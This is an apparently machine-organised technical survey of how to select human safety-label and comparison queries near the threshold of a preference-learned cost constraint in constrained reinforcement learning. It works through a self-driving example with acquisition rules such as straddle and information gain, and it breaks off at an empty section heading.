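# Choosing preference queries near the boundary of a learned safety constraint

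## What a preference-learned safety constraint is, and where its boundary lies

A safety constraint limits how an automated agent may behave while it pursues its task. Engineers can write some constraints down directly, such as a top speed. Others exist mainly in people's judgement, and researchers estimate those by showing people recorded behaviour and asking for a verdict. Each of these queries takes somebody's time and usually money. One appealing way to reduce the number of queries is to ask mostly about behaviour near the boundary between safe and unsafe, because a small error there in the learned constraint changes what the agent may do. The alternative, generic uncertainty sampling, queries wherever the model's predictions are least certain, regardless of the boundary. Choosing between the two requires a clear idea of where the boundary is, and the most common kind of label, a comparison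 of two behaviours, does not show this.

Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, use a driving simulator for an example in which a car maker must choose a controller for a self-driving car. The controller is the program that steers and accelerates the car, which should be fast but must not come too close to other cars. Speed is easy to score. Closeness is harder because ten metres may be enough in a slow queue but too close on a motorway. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) explain in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* that a formula for unsafe driving would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes, account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and settle questions people disagree on.

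### Reward, cost and threshold

Call a recorded stretch of driving a trajectory, written $\tau$. A reward $R(\tau)$ measures how fast it was and a cost $C(\tau)$ how unsafe. The standard formulation, a constrained Markov decision process, asks for the policy $\pi$ (the controller's rule for choosing actions) that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(\tau)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C(\tau)] \le d.$$

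The expectation is over the trajectories the policy produces, and $d$ is the threshold, the highest acceptable cost. Engineers normally supply both $C$ and $d$. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) treat both as unknown in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. They replace $C$ with a cost model, a function learned from people's labels, and fold the threshold into it so that the limit becomes zero. This loses no information, because a cost of 7 under a limit of 10 is equivalent to a cost of −3 under a limit of 0. Behaviours with negative cost are then safe, those with positive cost are unsafe, and those whose true cost is exactly zero form the constraint boundary.

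Instead of using a constraint, a designer could subtract a penalty for closeness from the reward. Lindner and colleagues show why such a penalty transfers poorly to new situations. When three vehicles blocked the road in their simulator, the penalised controller traded safety for speed and tried to drive through them, while the constrained controller stopped. When the task changed to pulling over at the roadside, the same penalty was too strong, and the penalised controller failed at the task.

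The constraint limits only the average cost, so a controller can satisfy it and still drive unsafe journeys. A controller whose journeys cost −3 half the time and +1 the other half has an average of −1 and passes, though half its journeys are unsafe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its own guarantee applies to the average and not to each trajectory. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) started from a condition on every response of a language model and relaxed it to an average, because the stricter condition is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. For now, suppose that each controller always drives the same trajectory, so that its average cost equals its actual cost.

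### What comparisons leave open

People can rarely put a number on how unsafe a drive was, but they can often say which of two drives was safer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons, which is that a rater may be unable to decide between scores of 7.3 and 8.1 yet confidently pick the better of two responses.

To learn costs from such answers one needs a model of how costs produce them. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. For costs it reads

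$$P(A \text{ judged safer than } B) = \sigma\big(C(B) - C(A)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal costs give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Fitting the cost model means adjusting the costs until these probabilities match the recorded answers as well as possible.

Suppose controller A has a cost of −1.0 and controller B a cost of −0.2. Both are safe, and a person will pick A as the safer one with probability $\sigma(0.8)$, about 69%. Now add 5 to every cost. A has 4.0 and B has 4.8, both far over the limit, and the probability is still $\sigma(0.8)$. The constant cancels in the subtraction:

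$$(C(B)+k) - (C(A)+k) = C(B) - C(A).$$

This holds for every pair, so a million comparisons would fit both sets of costs equally well, although one set permits both controllers and the other forbids both. Comparisons determine the order of behaviours and the distances between them, but not where the threshold falls in that order.

The model is identifiable only up to an additive constant, as Fang and colleagues put it. Statisticians usually fix the constant by convention, either by making all the scores sum to zero or by setting one reference item's score to zero. Either convention works for ranking tennis players. For safety, making the scores sum to zero would put the threshold at the average score of the drives in the dataset, which depends on which drives happened to be collected. Setting a reference item's score to zero works only if that item lies on the threshold.

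Labellers of language-model output usually compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own free constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore describes the zero level as arbitrary for each prompt. The same would be true of each scene in a driving dataset if people only compared drives through the same scene.

Some systems leave this ambiguity unresolved. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train their cost model on comparisons alone, then require the average cost to stay at or below a limit, normally zero. Their proof bounds the chance that the average *learned* cost exceeds the limit, but the cost model's training data has no labels connecting a cost of zero to what people consider harmful.

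### An imagined trajectory on the threshold

The usual remedy adds another kind of question. A safety label records whether one trajectory, judged on its own, is safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues and Li and colleagues fit it into the Bradley–Terry model with the same device. They imagine a trajectory $\tau_0$ that lies exactly on the threshold, with a cost of zero, and treat the verdict "safe" as a judgement that the trajectory on the screen is safer than $\tau_0$. Then

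$$P(\tau \text{ labelled safe}) = \sigma\big(C(\tau_0) - C(\tau)\big) = \sigma\big(-C(\tau)\big).$$

The formula uses only the imagined trajectory's cost, so nobody has to find or film the trajectory itself. The constant no longer cancels, because the cost of $\tau_0$ stays at zero when the other costs shift. Controller A, with a cost of −1.0, gets the label "safe" with probability 73%. After the shift raises its cost to 4.0, that probability falls below 2%. Three "safe" labels for A are therefore tens of thousands of times more probable under the original costs than under the shifted ones.

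This approach assumes that people waver when judging a single drive in the same way, and to the same degree, as when comparing two. Someone with a firm rule, such as never leaving less than a two-second gap, would not fit this assumption.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) anchors the zero differently, by letting labellers reject every response on offer. A score above zero means that labellers prefer the response to rejecting them all. The rejection point varies with the prompt, on the grounds that people tolerate small errors more readily in a creative text than in a factual answer. One anchor is not always enough. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), each response has a mean score and its own spread. The paper proves that comparisons cannot identify the mean and the spread, but that labels against two fixed thresholds can.

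Mixing comparisons with safety labels can itself make a safe response count as unsafe, as Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) show with a toy case in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. One very safe response has a fixed cost of −0.9. Another is also labelled safe but is a little less harmless, and its cost is fitted. Each comparison between them pushes the fitted cost up, away from −0.9, and each safety label pulls it down below zero, the safety threshold. With $k$ responses there are $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels. At five responses the comparisons outnumber the labels two to one, and the fitted cost settles at about +0.1, which counts as unsafe even though people labelled the response safe.

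The arithmetic is right, but the example is one-sided. It treats every comparison as pushing the cost up, although comparisons with truly unsafe responses would push it down. It also holds the safest response at −0.9, although training could satisfy the ranking by lowering that score. The example therefore proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. It also shows that the position of the zero can depend on the mix of labels, and Pandit and colleagues respond by training their own cost model on safety labels only.

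### Near ties and the threshold are different places

"Boundary" can now mean two things, and confusing them leads to the wrong queries. The answer to a comparison is hardest to predict when the two trajectories have almost equal costs. Such a near-tie pair lies on the dividing line between "A is safer" and "B is safer", which has nothing to do with the dividing line between safe and unsafe. Here are both formulas applied to four pairs of drives:

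| Pair of drives | Costs | Chance that a person picks the first as safer | Chance of a "safe" label for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that keep a long gap | −3.0 and −2.9 | 52% | 95% and 95% |
| Two that almost touch other cars | +3.0 and +3.1 | 52% | 5% and 4% |
| One cautious, one reckless | −2.0 and +2.0 | 98% | 88% and 12% |
| Two at the edge of an acceptable gap | −0.1 and +0.1 | 55% | 52% and 48% |

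The long-gap pair is a near tie about three units from the threshold. A rule that selects unpredictable comparisons would rate it among the best questions available, although the answer would only show which of two clearly acceptable drives is slightly gentler. The same rule would give the pair of near-collisions an identical rating. The cautious and reckless drives are on opposite sides of the threshold, but so far apart that almost anyone could predict the answer, and the threshold could still be anywhere in the four units between them. Only the last pair is both a near tie and close to the threshold. Even there, a comparison shows the learner which drive is safer but not whether either is safe. A boundary-targeted query is chosen to determine which side of the threshold some behaviour is on.

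Test results from Dai and colleagues fit this separation. Their cost models ordered 70% to 76% of test pairs correctly, but classified about 85% to 96% of single responses correctly as safe or unsafe. Two responses with nearly equal costs can be hard to rank but easy to classify if both are well inside the safe region. Labellers may also be noisier on one task than on the other, so near ties may not explain the whole gap.

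### Enforcing a constraint that is only partly known

With finitely many labels, a cost model yields an estimate and a margin of doubt. Conservative enforcement permits a behaviour only if its cost would be acceptable at the bad end of that margin:

$$\mu(\tau) + \beta\, s(\tau) \le 0.$$

Here $\mu$ is the estimated cost, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\beta$ is a number the designer raises for more caution. The rule is standard in safe Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for tuning a machine by trial and error while keeping each trial safe. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) gives the rule in this cost form. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses a safety score instead, and requires the score minus its margin to stay above the threshold.

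Lindner and colleagues use both ends of the confidence interval to sort controllers. If the whole interval is at or below zero, the controller is safe with high probability. If the whole interval is above zero, it is unsafe with high probability. Otherwise, the interval contains zero and the controller is in the undecided region. Conservative enforcement forbids both undecided and unsafe controllers.

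Take three controllers that keep different gaps to the car in front, set $\beta = 2$, and let new labels halve the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25:

| Gap to the car in front | Estimated cost | Cost plus margin, before | Cost plus margin, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | −3.0 | −2.0, allowed | −2.5, allowed |
| 15 metres | −0.6 | +0.4, forbidden | −0.1, allowed |
| 4 metres | +3.0 | +4.0, forbidden | +3.5, forbidden |

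If the 15-metre controller is safe, the labels on it allow a useful way of driving. Labels on the other two controllers change no decisions, which is the basic reason to choose queries near the boundary.

Closeness to the threshold matters only relative to the uncertainty in the estimate. With $s = 2$, the 40-metre controller would have a cost plus margin of +1.0 and fall in the undecided region too, although its estimate is as far from zero as before. Labels also seldom affect only the behaviours they describe. A cost model shares its parameters across behaviours, so a query about a 4-metre gap may sharpen the estimate at 15 metres. Finally, the table keeps the estimates fixed, whereas real labels would change them and might show that the 15-metre controller is unsafe after all.

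Suppose people have given safety labels only for the 40-metre controller, and its cost is still uncertain by 0.5. Enough comparisons between it and the 15-metre controller can measure the *difference* in cost to any desired precision, but they leave the constant free, so the 0.5 uncertainty also applies to the 15-metre controller. With an estimate of −0.6, that controller's cost plus margin cannot fall below +0.4. It stays forbidden until people provide more safety labels, however many comparisons they make.

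Among these works, only Lindner and colleagues test queries aimed at the undecided region, and they restrict these to undecided controllers that would outperform the best one already known to be safe. However, their learner gets noisy readings of the constraint for single controllers rather than comparisons. The "expanders" in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* are similar. They are safe points whose measurement would enlarge the safe set, but they can approach the boundary only from the safe side. Chirra and colleagues use a different criterion, querying trajectories that contain unfamiliar states.

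It also matters what the standard deviation measures. *Safety by Design* (2026) distinguishes randomness in the cost incurred when the agent acts from statistical uncertainty in the estimate. More labels reduce the uncertainty in the estimate, but not the variation in a controller that drives well one day and badly the next. The constraint in Chittepu and colleagues has the same form as the formula above, a mean plus a multiple of a standard deviation, but its standard deviation is the spread of learned costs over sampled responses. The margin therefore protects against having sampled too few responses, but it does not widen when the cost model is wrong.

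### The constraint gap

The constraint gap is the mismatch between the constraint that a system enforces and the true one. It consists of safe behaviour that the system forbids and unsafe behaviour that it allows. "Tightening" a learned constraint means closing this gap, which can make the constraint less strict. An overcautious constraint is tightened by allowing more safe behaviour, as happened when the 15-metre controller was allowed.

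A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between forbidding safe drives and allowing unsafe ones. Suppose 700 of 1,000 drives are safe and 300 are unsafe. A cautious rule forbids 90 safe drives and allows 10 unsafe ones, while a lax rule forbids 10 safe drives and allows 90 unsafe ones. Both rules are right 90% of the time, but the lax one allows nine times as many unsafe drives. Any study of query selection therefore has to report the two errors separately.

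Existing methods can learn constraints that are too strict or too loose. Chirra and colleagues prove that, given enough feedback, their learned cost can err only by being too strict. Their evaluators label a whole segment of driving unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe, so the learned cost also marks a harmless state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. In simulations by Li and colleagues, this method was too strict, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry cost model was too loose.

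Their explanation for the looseness complicates the case for aiming queries at the threshold. Suppose a controller no longer always drives the same way, and produces nine drives with a cost of −1 and one pile-up with a true cost of +12. The average is +0.3, so the constraint should forbid it. A cost model that scores the pile-up at +4 puts all ten drives on the correct side of zero, but the average falls to −0.5 and the controller is allowed. Comparisons hardly expose the error, because under Bradley–Terry people already prefer a drive at −1 to one at +4 more than 99% of the time, so raising the +4 to +12 barely changes the predicted preference. More labels near the threshold would not help either, since the error is in how bad the pile-up was. Li and colleagues address the problem through the training loss, which pushes the costs of unsafe trajectories further above zero, and do not change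 how queries are chosen.

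## How selection rules score candidate queries

A selection rule, or acquisition function, scores every unlabelled behaviour. The system shows the highest-scoring behaviour to a person, updates the cost model with the answer and rescores the rest. Most rules use the two quantities that conservative enforcement also needs, the estimated cost $\mu$ and its standard deviation $s$, but weigh them differently and so select different queries.

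Five trajectories are enough to show this. The threshold is zero, and each interval reaches two standard deviations either side of the estimate.

| Trajectory | $\mu$ | $s$ | Interval | Status | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 1 | −5 to −1 | safe | 5 |
| B | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.8 to +0.4 | undecided | 8 |
| C | +0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 to +1.8 | undecided | 4 |
| D | +4 | 1.5 | +1 to +7 | unsafe | 9 |
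| E | −0.1 | 0.02 | −0.14 to −0.06 | safe | 6 |

Conservative enforcement allows A and E. E has the higher reward, so for now the agent drives E.

### Largest variance and ensemble disagreement

The simplest rule queries the trajectory with the largest $s$, in this case D, which is almost certainly unsafe. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes this rule as completely agnostic to the threshold. The rule usually uses a Gaussian process, a model that gives every input a mean and a standard deviation and assumes that similar inputs have similar values. With numerical measurements, the standard deviations depend only on which inputs have been measured, not on the results. One could therefore choose all the queries before getting the first answer, and they would be the same for any threshold.

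Neural networks do not supply a standard deviation, so researchers train several and measure how much their predictions differ. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) sampled many pairs of short clips, had every reward model in an ensemble predict which clip the person would prefer, and queried the pairs whose predictions varied most. The paper calls this method a crude approximation and reports that in some tasks it made performance worse. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. For each prompt, it samples sixteen responses, computes the variance of the predicted choice across 100 ensemble members for every pair, and sends the pair with the highest variance to a simulated labeller.

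Disagreement about a query's cost and disagreement about its answer can select different queries. Models might put D's cost anywhere from 1 to 7, yet nearly all of them would predict the label "unsafe". In the example, the standard deviation of the predicted chance of a "safe" label is 0.18 for C, 0.11 for B, 0.06 for D, 0.05 for A and 0.01 for E. (These figures assume the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve $\Phi$.) A rule based on disagreement about cost therefore selects D, while one based on disagreement about the safety label selects C. So when the queries ask for safety labels, a rule that doesn't use the threshold explicitly may still favour queries near it. The same isn't true of comparisons, because their answers are hardest to predict when the two options are nearly tied, even if both are far from the threshold.

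### Model uncertainty and inherent ambiguity

Suppose an ensemble of ten models predicts the answers to two queries. On the first, all ten predict a 50% chance of "yes". On the second, five predict 10% and five predict 90%. The average prediction is 50% for both, so a rule that scores queries by how unpredictable their answers are gives them the same score.

Two queries can have the same average predicted probability of a "yes", 50%, but differ in how much their answers reveal about which models are right. If every model in the ensemble predicts 50%, the uncertainty is inherent ambiguity, and neither answer favours one model over another. If half the models predict 90% and the other half predict 10%, it is model uncertainty, and either answer is evidence against half the ensemble. A "yes" moves the odds that the 90% group is right from even to nine to one.

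Information gain separates the two cases. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, call their version BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. For $M$ models with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average $\bar p$, it is

$$h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m), \qquad h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The coin toss scores $1-1=0$ bits, and the split ensemble scores $1-0.47$, or about 0.53 bits.

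Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about the model's parameters. Computing this directly requires updating the model for every candidate query and every possible answer. Houlsby and colleagues show that the formula above gives the same value using only the model's current predictions. In the small ensemble, uncertainty about which group is right falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits after either answer, a gain of 0.53 bits, matching the formula.

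A near tie can therefore be uninformative, but only if all the models confidently predict a tie. The formula would also give a score of zero to a query on which ten networks make the same mistake, because their predictions agree.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists three criteria used with ensembles: the variance of the outputs, their standard deviation and their average entropy. Average entropy is a poor guide if used alone, because it is the term that information gain subtracts. It is 1 bit for the coin toss and 0.47 for the split ensemble, so it selects the coin toss, even though the information gain there is zero. Variance ranks these two queries correctly but differs from information gain elsewhere. For example, predictions split between 40% and 60% have the same variance as predictions split between 1% and 21%, but the information gains are 0.03 and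 0.09 bits.

For single trajectories under the probit model, Houlsby and colleagues give a close approximation that needs only the mean and standard deviation:

$$h\!\left(\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{s^2+1}}\right)\right)-\frac{k}{\sqrt{s^2+k^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(s^2+k^2)}\right), \qquad k=\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi\ln 2}{2}}\approx 1.04.$$

C scores 0.12 bits, D 0.05, A and B about 0.04 each, and E almost nothing. Choosing C looks sensible, but D outranks B even though D is clearly unsafe. This is because the score measures information gained about the cost, whatever the cost's value, and B's cost is already known fairly precisely. If people could give numerical readings with constant noise, the second term would be the same for every trajectory, the gain would rise with $s$, and the rule would select D.

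### Distance to the threshold and the straddle rule

Querying the trajectory with the smallest $|\mu|$ ignores uncertainty, so it can select a trajectory whose status is already settled. Here it selects E, whose estimate is only 0.1 from the threshold, but that distance is five of E's standard deviations.

Dividing the distance by the standard deviation fixes this particular mistake. The chance that the model has put a trajectory on the wrong side is

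$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{s}\right),$$

which is 25% for B, 16% for C and below 1% for the others. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, tried this rule and an equivalent one based on entropy. They found that once such a rule has located one point near the boundary it keeps choosing neighbours of that point. The reason is that a behaviour exactly on the threshold keeps a 50% chance of misclassification however precisely one measures it.

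Their remedy was the straddle rule, which rewards uncertainty and subtracts distance:

$$\kappa s-|\mu|, \qquad \kappa=1.96.$$

On a two-dimensional test function, the straddle rule needed an average of 106 measurements to classify 99% of points correctly, compared with 207 for largest variance and 617 for random choice. The entropy rule had not reached 99% after 10,000 measurements. The experiment tested boundary targeting itself, but the learner received numerical values rather than human answers.

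With $\kappa=2$ the scores are 0.6 for C, 0.4 for B, −0.06 for E and −1 for both A and D. A positive score means that the interval contains the threshold, so straddle prefers undecided trajectories whenever there are any. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (2013) uses nearly the same rule. At each step, its algorithm narrows the intervals of the unclassified points, removes every point whose interval no longer contains the threshold, and measures the most ambiguous of the rest. Ambiguity is the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of the interval. C's interval runs from −0.6 to +1.8, so its ambiguity is 0.6, the same as its straddle score.

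The query that straddle selects depends heavily on $\kappa$. In the example, it is E for $\kappa$ below about 0.36, B up to 1.33, C up to 3.78 and D beyond that. The rule is the same as smallest distance when $\kappa$ is zero, and approaches largest variance as $\kappa$ grows. The 2013 algorithm increases the multiplier with the number of queries and candidates, as its guarantee requires. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms* (2024) instead draws a new $\kappa^2$ at each step from a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and replaces negative scores with zero. In the example, that would select C about 41% of the time and B 39%. In nearly all the remaining draws, every score is zero.

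Wang, Garrett and colleagues (2018), in *Active model learning and diverse action sampling for task and motion planning*, used the fixed version of straddle to learn when a simulated robot can pour successfully. Their score could be the share of liquid that lands in the cup minus a target share, so zero marks the edge of success. Their method needed this number for every attempt, not just a record of success or failure. A safety constraint learned from people doesn't come with such a measurement.

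### The best choice that could still be safe

None of these rules considers whether anybody would want the behaviour. The rule of Lindner and colleagues does. It first finds $\bar r$, the highest reward among trajectories that are safe with high probability, and then keeps only the candidates that could beat it:

$$\mathcal U=\{\tau:\ \mu-\beta s\le 0<\mu+\beta s \ \text{ and }\ R(\tau)>\bar r\}.$$

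The greedy version queries the member of $\mathcal U$ with the largest $s$, updates the intervals, and stops when $\mathcal U$ is empty. Here E sets $\bar r$ at 6. B and C are undecided, but C's reward is only 4, so only B is left. Without the reward condition, the rule would have selected C, as straddle does.

The original, non-greedy version works in rounds, planning all of a round's queries in advance and discarding the observations from earlier rounds. Each plan aims to reduce the largest uncertainty within $\mathcal U$, but the queries can fall outside $\mathcal U$. A label on D could still be useful if D shared with B the feature that makes B uncertain.

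Here are all the scores together:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation | 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.02 | D |
| Disagreement about the safety label | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | C |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.00 | C |
| Smallest distance | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.1 | E |
| Chance of misclassification | 0.1% | 25% | 16% | 0.4% | 0% | B |
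| Straddle, $\kappa=2$ | −1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1 | −0.06 | C |
| Largest standard deviation in $\mathcal U$ | – | 0.3 | – | – | – | B |

Suppose the system collects enough labels to settle whether the trajectory it selects is safe. Labels on D would almost certainly change nothing, because enforcement already forbids D and D has a 0.4% chance of being safe. Labels on A or E would confirm permissions the agent already has. If C turns out to be safe, enforcement will stop wrongly forbidding it and the constraint gap will shrink, but the agent will still drive E because C's reward is lower. B has a 75% chance of being safe, and allowing it would raise the reward from 6 to 8. If B turns out to be unsafe, it stays forbidden and the agent continues to drive E.

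B is the better query for finding the best safe controller for one task, but someone who wants an accurate constraint also has reason to ask about C, since a later task might reward it. Lindner and colleagues favour constraints partly because they transfer to new tasks, but their selection rule loses some of that advantage by leaving the constraint vague wherever the first task offered little reward.

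A behaviour may need many labels before enforcement allows it. If B's estimate stays at −0.2, its standard deviation has to fall from 0.3 to 0.1. One numerical reading with a noise of 0.1 would achieve that. Under the probit model, it would take roughly 140 safety labels on B alone, and more if hard cases cause extra labelling mistakes. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* that yes-or-no answers are very noisy in the region of interest. If the cost model shares its parameters across behaviours, labels on other behaviours can also reduce the uncertainty about B, so it is important to know what a label reveals about other trajectories.

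### Counting the effect on other trajectories

Letham and colleagues compare rules that look ahead. For each candidate, the computer supposes that the answer is "safe" and recomputes the probability $\pi$ of being safe for a whole set of reference trajectories. It does the same for "unsafe", and weights the two outcomes by how likely each answer is. The candidate's score is the expected fall in total uncertainty about status:

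$$\sum_q h\big(\pi(\tau_q)\big)-\mathbb E_y\Big[\sum_q h\big(\pi(\tau_q\mid \tau,y)\big)\Big].$$

This is information gain about which side of the threshold each trajectory lies on. It gives no credit for more precise estimates of costs far from the threshold. Bryan and colleagues thought that straddle worked because it approximated this kind of calculation with less computation.

The sum over other trajectories reduces how often a rule chooses queries near the edges of the space. Standard deviations are largest there because there are few neighbours, so a rule that scores each candidate on its own tends to choose queries there. In a six-dimensional test with simulated answers, 99% of such a rule's queries were near an edge, compared with 80% for the version with the sum and 47% for evenly spread queries. Straddle also favours the edges, and on an eight-dimensional problem it did worse than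 spreading the queries evenly.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, make a related criticism of plain information gain. They construct a case in which someone wants predictions between 0 and 1 but takes measurements at ever more distant points. The information about the model grows without limit while the information about the interval of interest shrinks to zero. In their experiments BALD also became less accurate as the pool of candidates grew, since a larger pool contains more oddities to choose from. They propose scoring a query $x$ by what its label $y$ reveals about the label $y_*$ of a randomly drawn target $x_*$:

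$$\mathbb E_{x_*}\big[I(y;y_*\mid x,x_*)\big],$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about one label from learning the other. The rule has no threshold in it and their tests were on ordinary classification. A designer could bring it closer to boundary targeting by drawing the targets from behaviours that the agent is likely to attempt and whose status is in doubt.

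### From single trajectories to pairs

The answer to a comparison depends on the difference between two costs, so the rules need the mean and variance of that difference:

$$\mu_1-\mu_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_1^2+s_2^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(C_1,C_2).$$

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) uses these in the information-gain formula to choose pairs of robot trajectories. The covariance strongly affects the gain. If the rewards of two trajectories are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the trajectories are nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.98, that figure drops to 0.1. For a trajectory paired with itself it is zero, and so is the information gain.

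Rules that only look for predictions near 50% have no such protection, and would rate an identical pair as the best query available. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, ran into this while learning an objective for a controller. They multiply closeness to 50% by a diversity term:

$$\big(0.5-|P-0.5|\big)\times\big(d_{\text{labelled}}+d_{\text{within}}\big).$$

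The rule scores a candidate pair of trajectories using two distances, one from the pair to the nearest pair that a person has already labelled and one between the two trajectories in the candidate pair. It was compared only with random selection.

These pair rules select queries for estimating differences in score, not the threshold. Bıyık and colleagues fix the score of one reference point at zero, but they choose the point arbitrarily, so this removes the free constant without establishing what is safe.

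To make a comparison serve as a boundary-targeted query, one can pair the candidate with a reference case of known status. Letham and colleagues remark that finding every configuration people prefer to a current baseline is a threshold problem, though they do not test it. If the reference has cost $c_0$, then

$$P(\tau \text{ judged safer than the reference})=\sigma\big(c_0-C(\tau)\big).$$

With $c_0=0$ this is the safety-label formula, and the imagined trajectory on the threshold has become a real one that people can look at.

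A reference slightly inside the limit also works, and E is the best of the five, although a label on E itself is almost useless. If people consistently judge B safer than E, then B is safe. If they consistently judge it less safe, the answer is less useful, because B might still lie in the narrow safe range between −0.1 and 0. Establishing E as a reference requires measuring its cost. Under the probit model, doing so to within 0.02 would take nearly 4,000 safety labels, so the approach makes sense only when many candidates share one reference.

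Other systems instead build each pair around the best behaviour. One variant from Bıyık and colleagues always includes the trajectory with the highest estimated reward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) does something similar for language models. It samples one plausible set of scores from its model, takes the top response, and pairs it with a second response that is either strong or has the largest variance in its predicted chance of winning. Such pairs refine the ranking of the best candidates, but they help in learning the constraint only if those candidates also happen to be near its boundary.

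A simpler option is to collect two safety labels along with the preference for each pair, as in the data format that Li and colleagues use. A designer could then score a pair by the straddle values of its two members, leaving any information gained from the comparison out of the score.

### Choosing a batch without near-duplicates

Labelling teams work in parallel, and retraining after every answer is slow, so systems usually send out queries in batches. Filling a batch of ten with the ten highest-scoring queries works badly. If C scores highest, slight variations on C probably score nearly as high, and most of their answers will be redundant.

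Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, compare several remedies for pairs. An exact search is out of the question, since there are about $2\times10^{16}$ ways to pick 10 queries from 200. One shortcut sorts the most informative queries into clusters and takes the central member of each. Another repeatedly finds the two most similar queries and drops the less informative one. Their preferred method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For two queries with scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $S$ between 0 and 1, a basic version gives the pair a weight of

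$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-S^2).$$

Suppose C has a straddle score of 0.6 and a near-copy with a score of 0.59, and the similarity between them is 0.98. Together they get a weight of 0.005. B has a score of only 0.4, but its similarity to C is 0.1, so B and C together get a weight of 0.057. B therefore joins the batch even though the copy has a higher score. For larger batches, the method adds one query at a time, choosing the one that increases the weight most.

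The measure of similarity between queries has to suit the kind of label. Biyik and colleagues use a linear model and describe each pair of trajectories by the difference between their features. A pair of cautious drives and a pair of reckless ones can have the same difference, which makes the pairs duplicates for comparisons under that model. The two pairs can still get different safety labels, so a measure for safety labels should compare the trajectories themselves.

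The batch version of the 2013 level-set algorithm uses another approach, which Gaussian processes make possible. After selecting C, the computer shrinks the standard deviations of C and its neighbours as if C had been measured, leaves the means unchanged, and scores every candidate again. If C's standard deviation halves to 0.3, its straddle score falls from 0.6 to zero and B is selected next. This works well for numerical measurements because their effect on the standard deviations does not depend on their values. The effect of a safety label or comparison depends on the answer, so the shrinkage is only a guess in those cases.

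Some batch rules allow more redundancy than they appear to. El Hasnaouy and colleagues measure each candidate's distance to pairs that people have already labelled, then take the top scorers all at once, so two near-copies can still enter the same batch. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* reduces this risk by taking one pair from each of 64 prompts, which keeps the batch varied as long as the prompts are varied.

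## What has been proved about label counts

Suppose behaviours lie on a line of length 1, ordered from safest to least safe, with the safety threshold somewhere along it. If people never mislabel, each label placed at the midpoint of the interval that could contain the threshold halves that interval, so seven labels narrow it to 1/128, which is below 0.01. With $n$ labels at random positions, the interval runs from the last "safe" label to the first "unsafe" one. Its expected length is about $2/(n+1)$, so narrowing it to 0.01 takes about 200 labels, or 99 if they are evenly spaced.

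Most of the reduction in labels comes from choosing points inside the undecided interval, and choosing the exact midpoint adds little. A learner that labelled a random point in the interval each time would shrink it by a third on average and reach a width of 0.01 in 12 labels.

On the line, boundary-targeted querying and generic uncertainty sampling choose the same queries when labels are error-free, because the learner is unsure only of the labels inside the undecided interval. The two strategies choose different queries when answers are noisy and behaviours differ in more than one respect.

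### Finding the best safe behaviour from noisy readings

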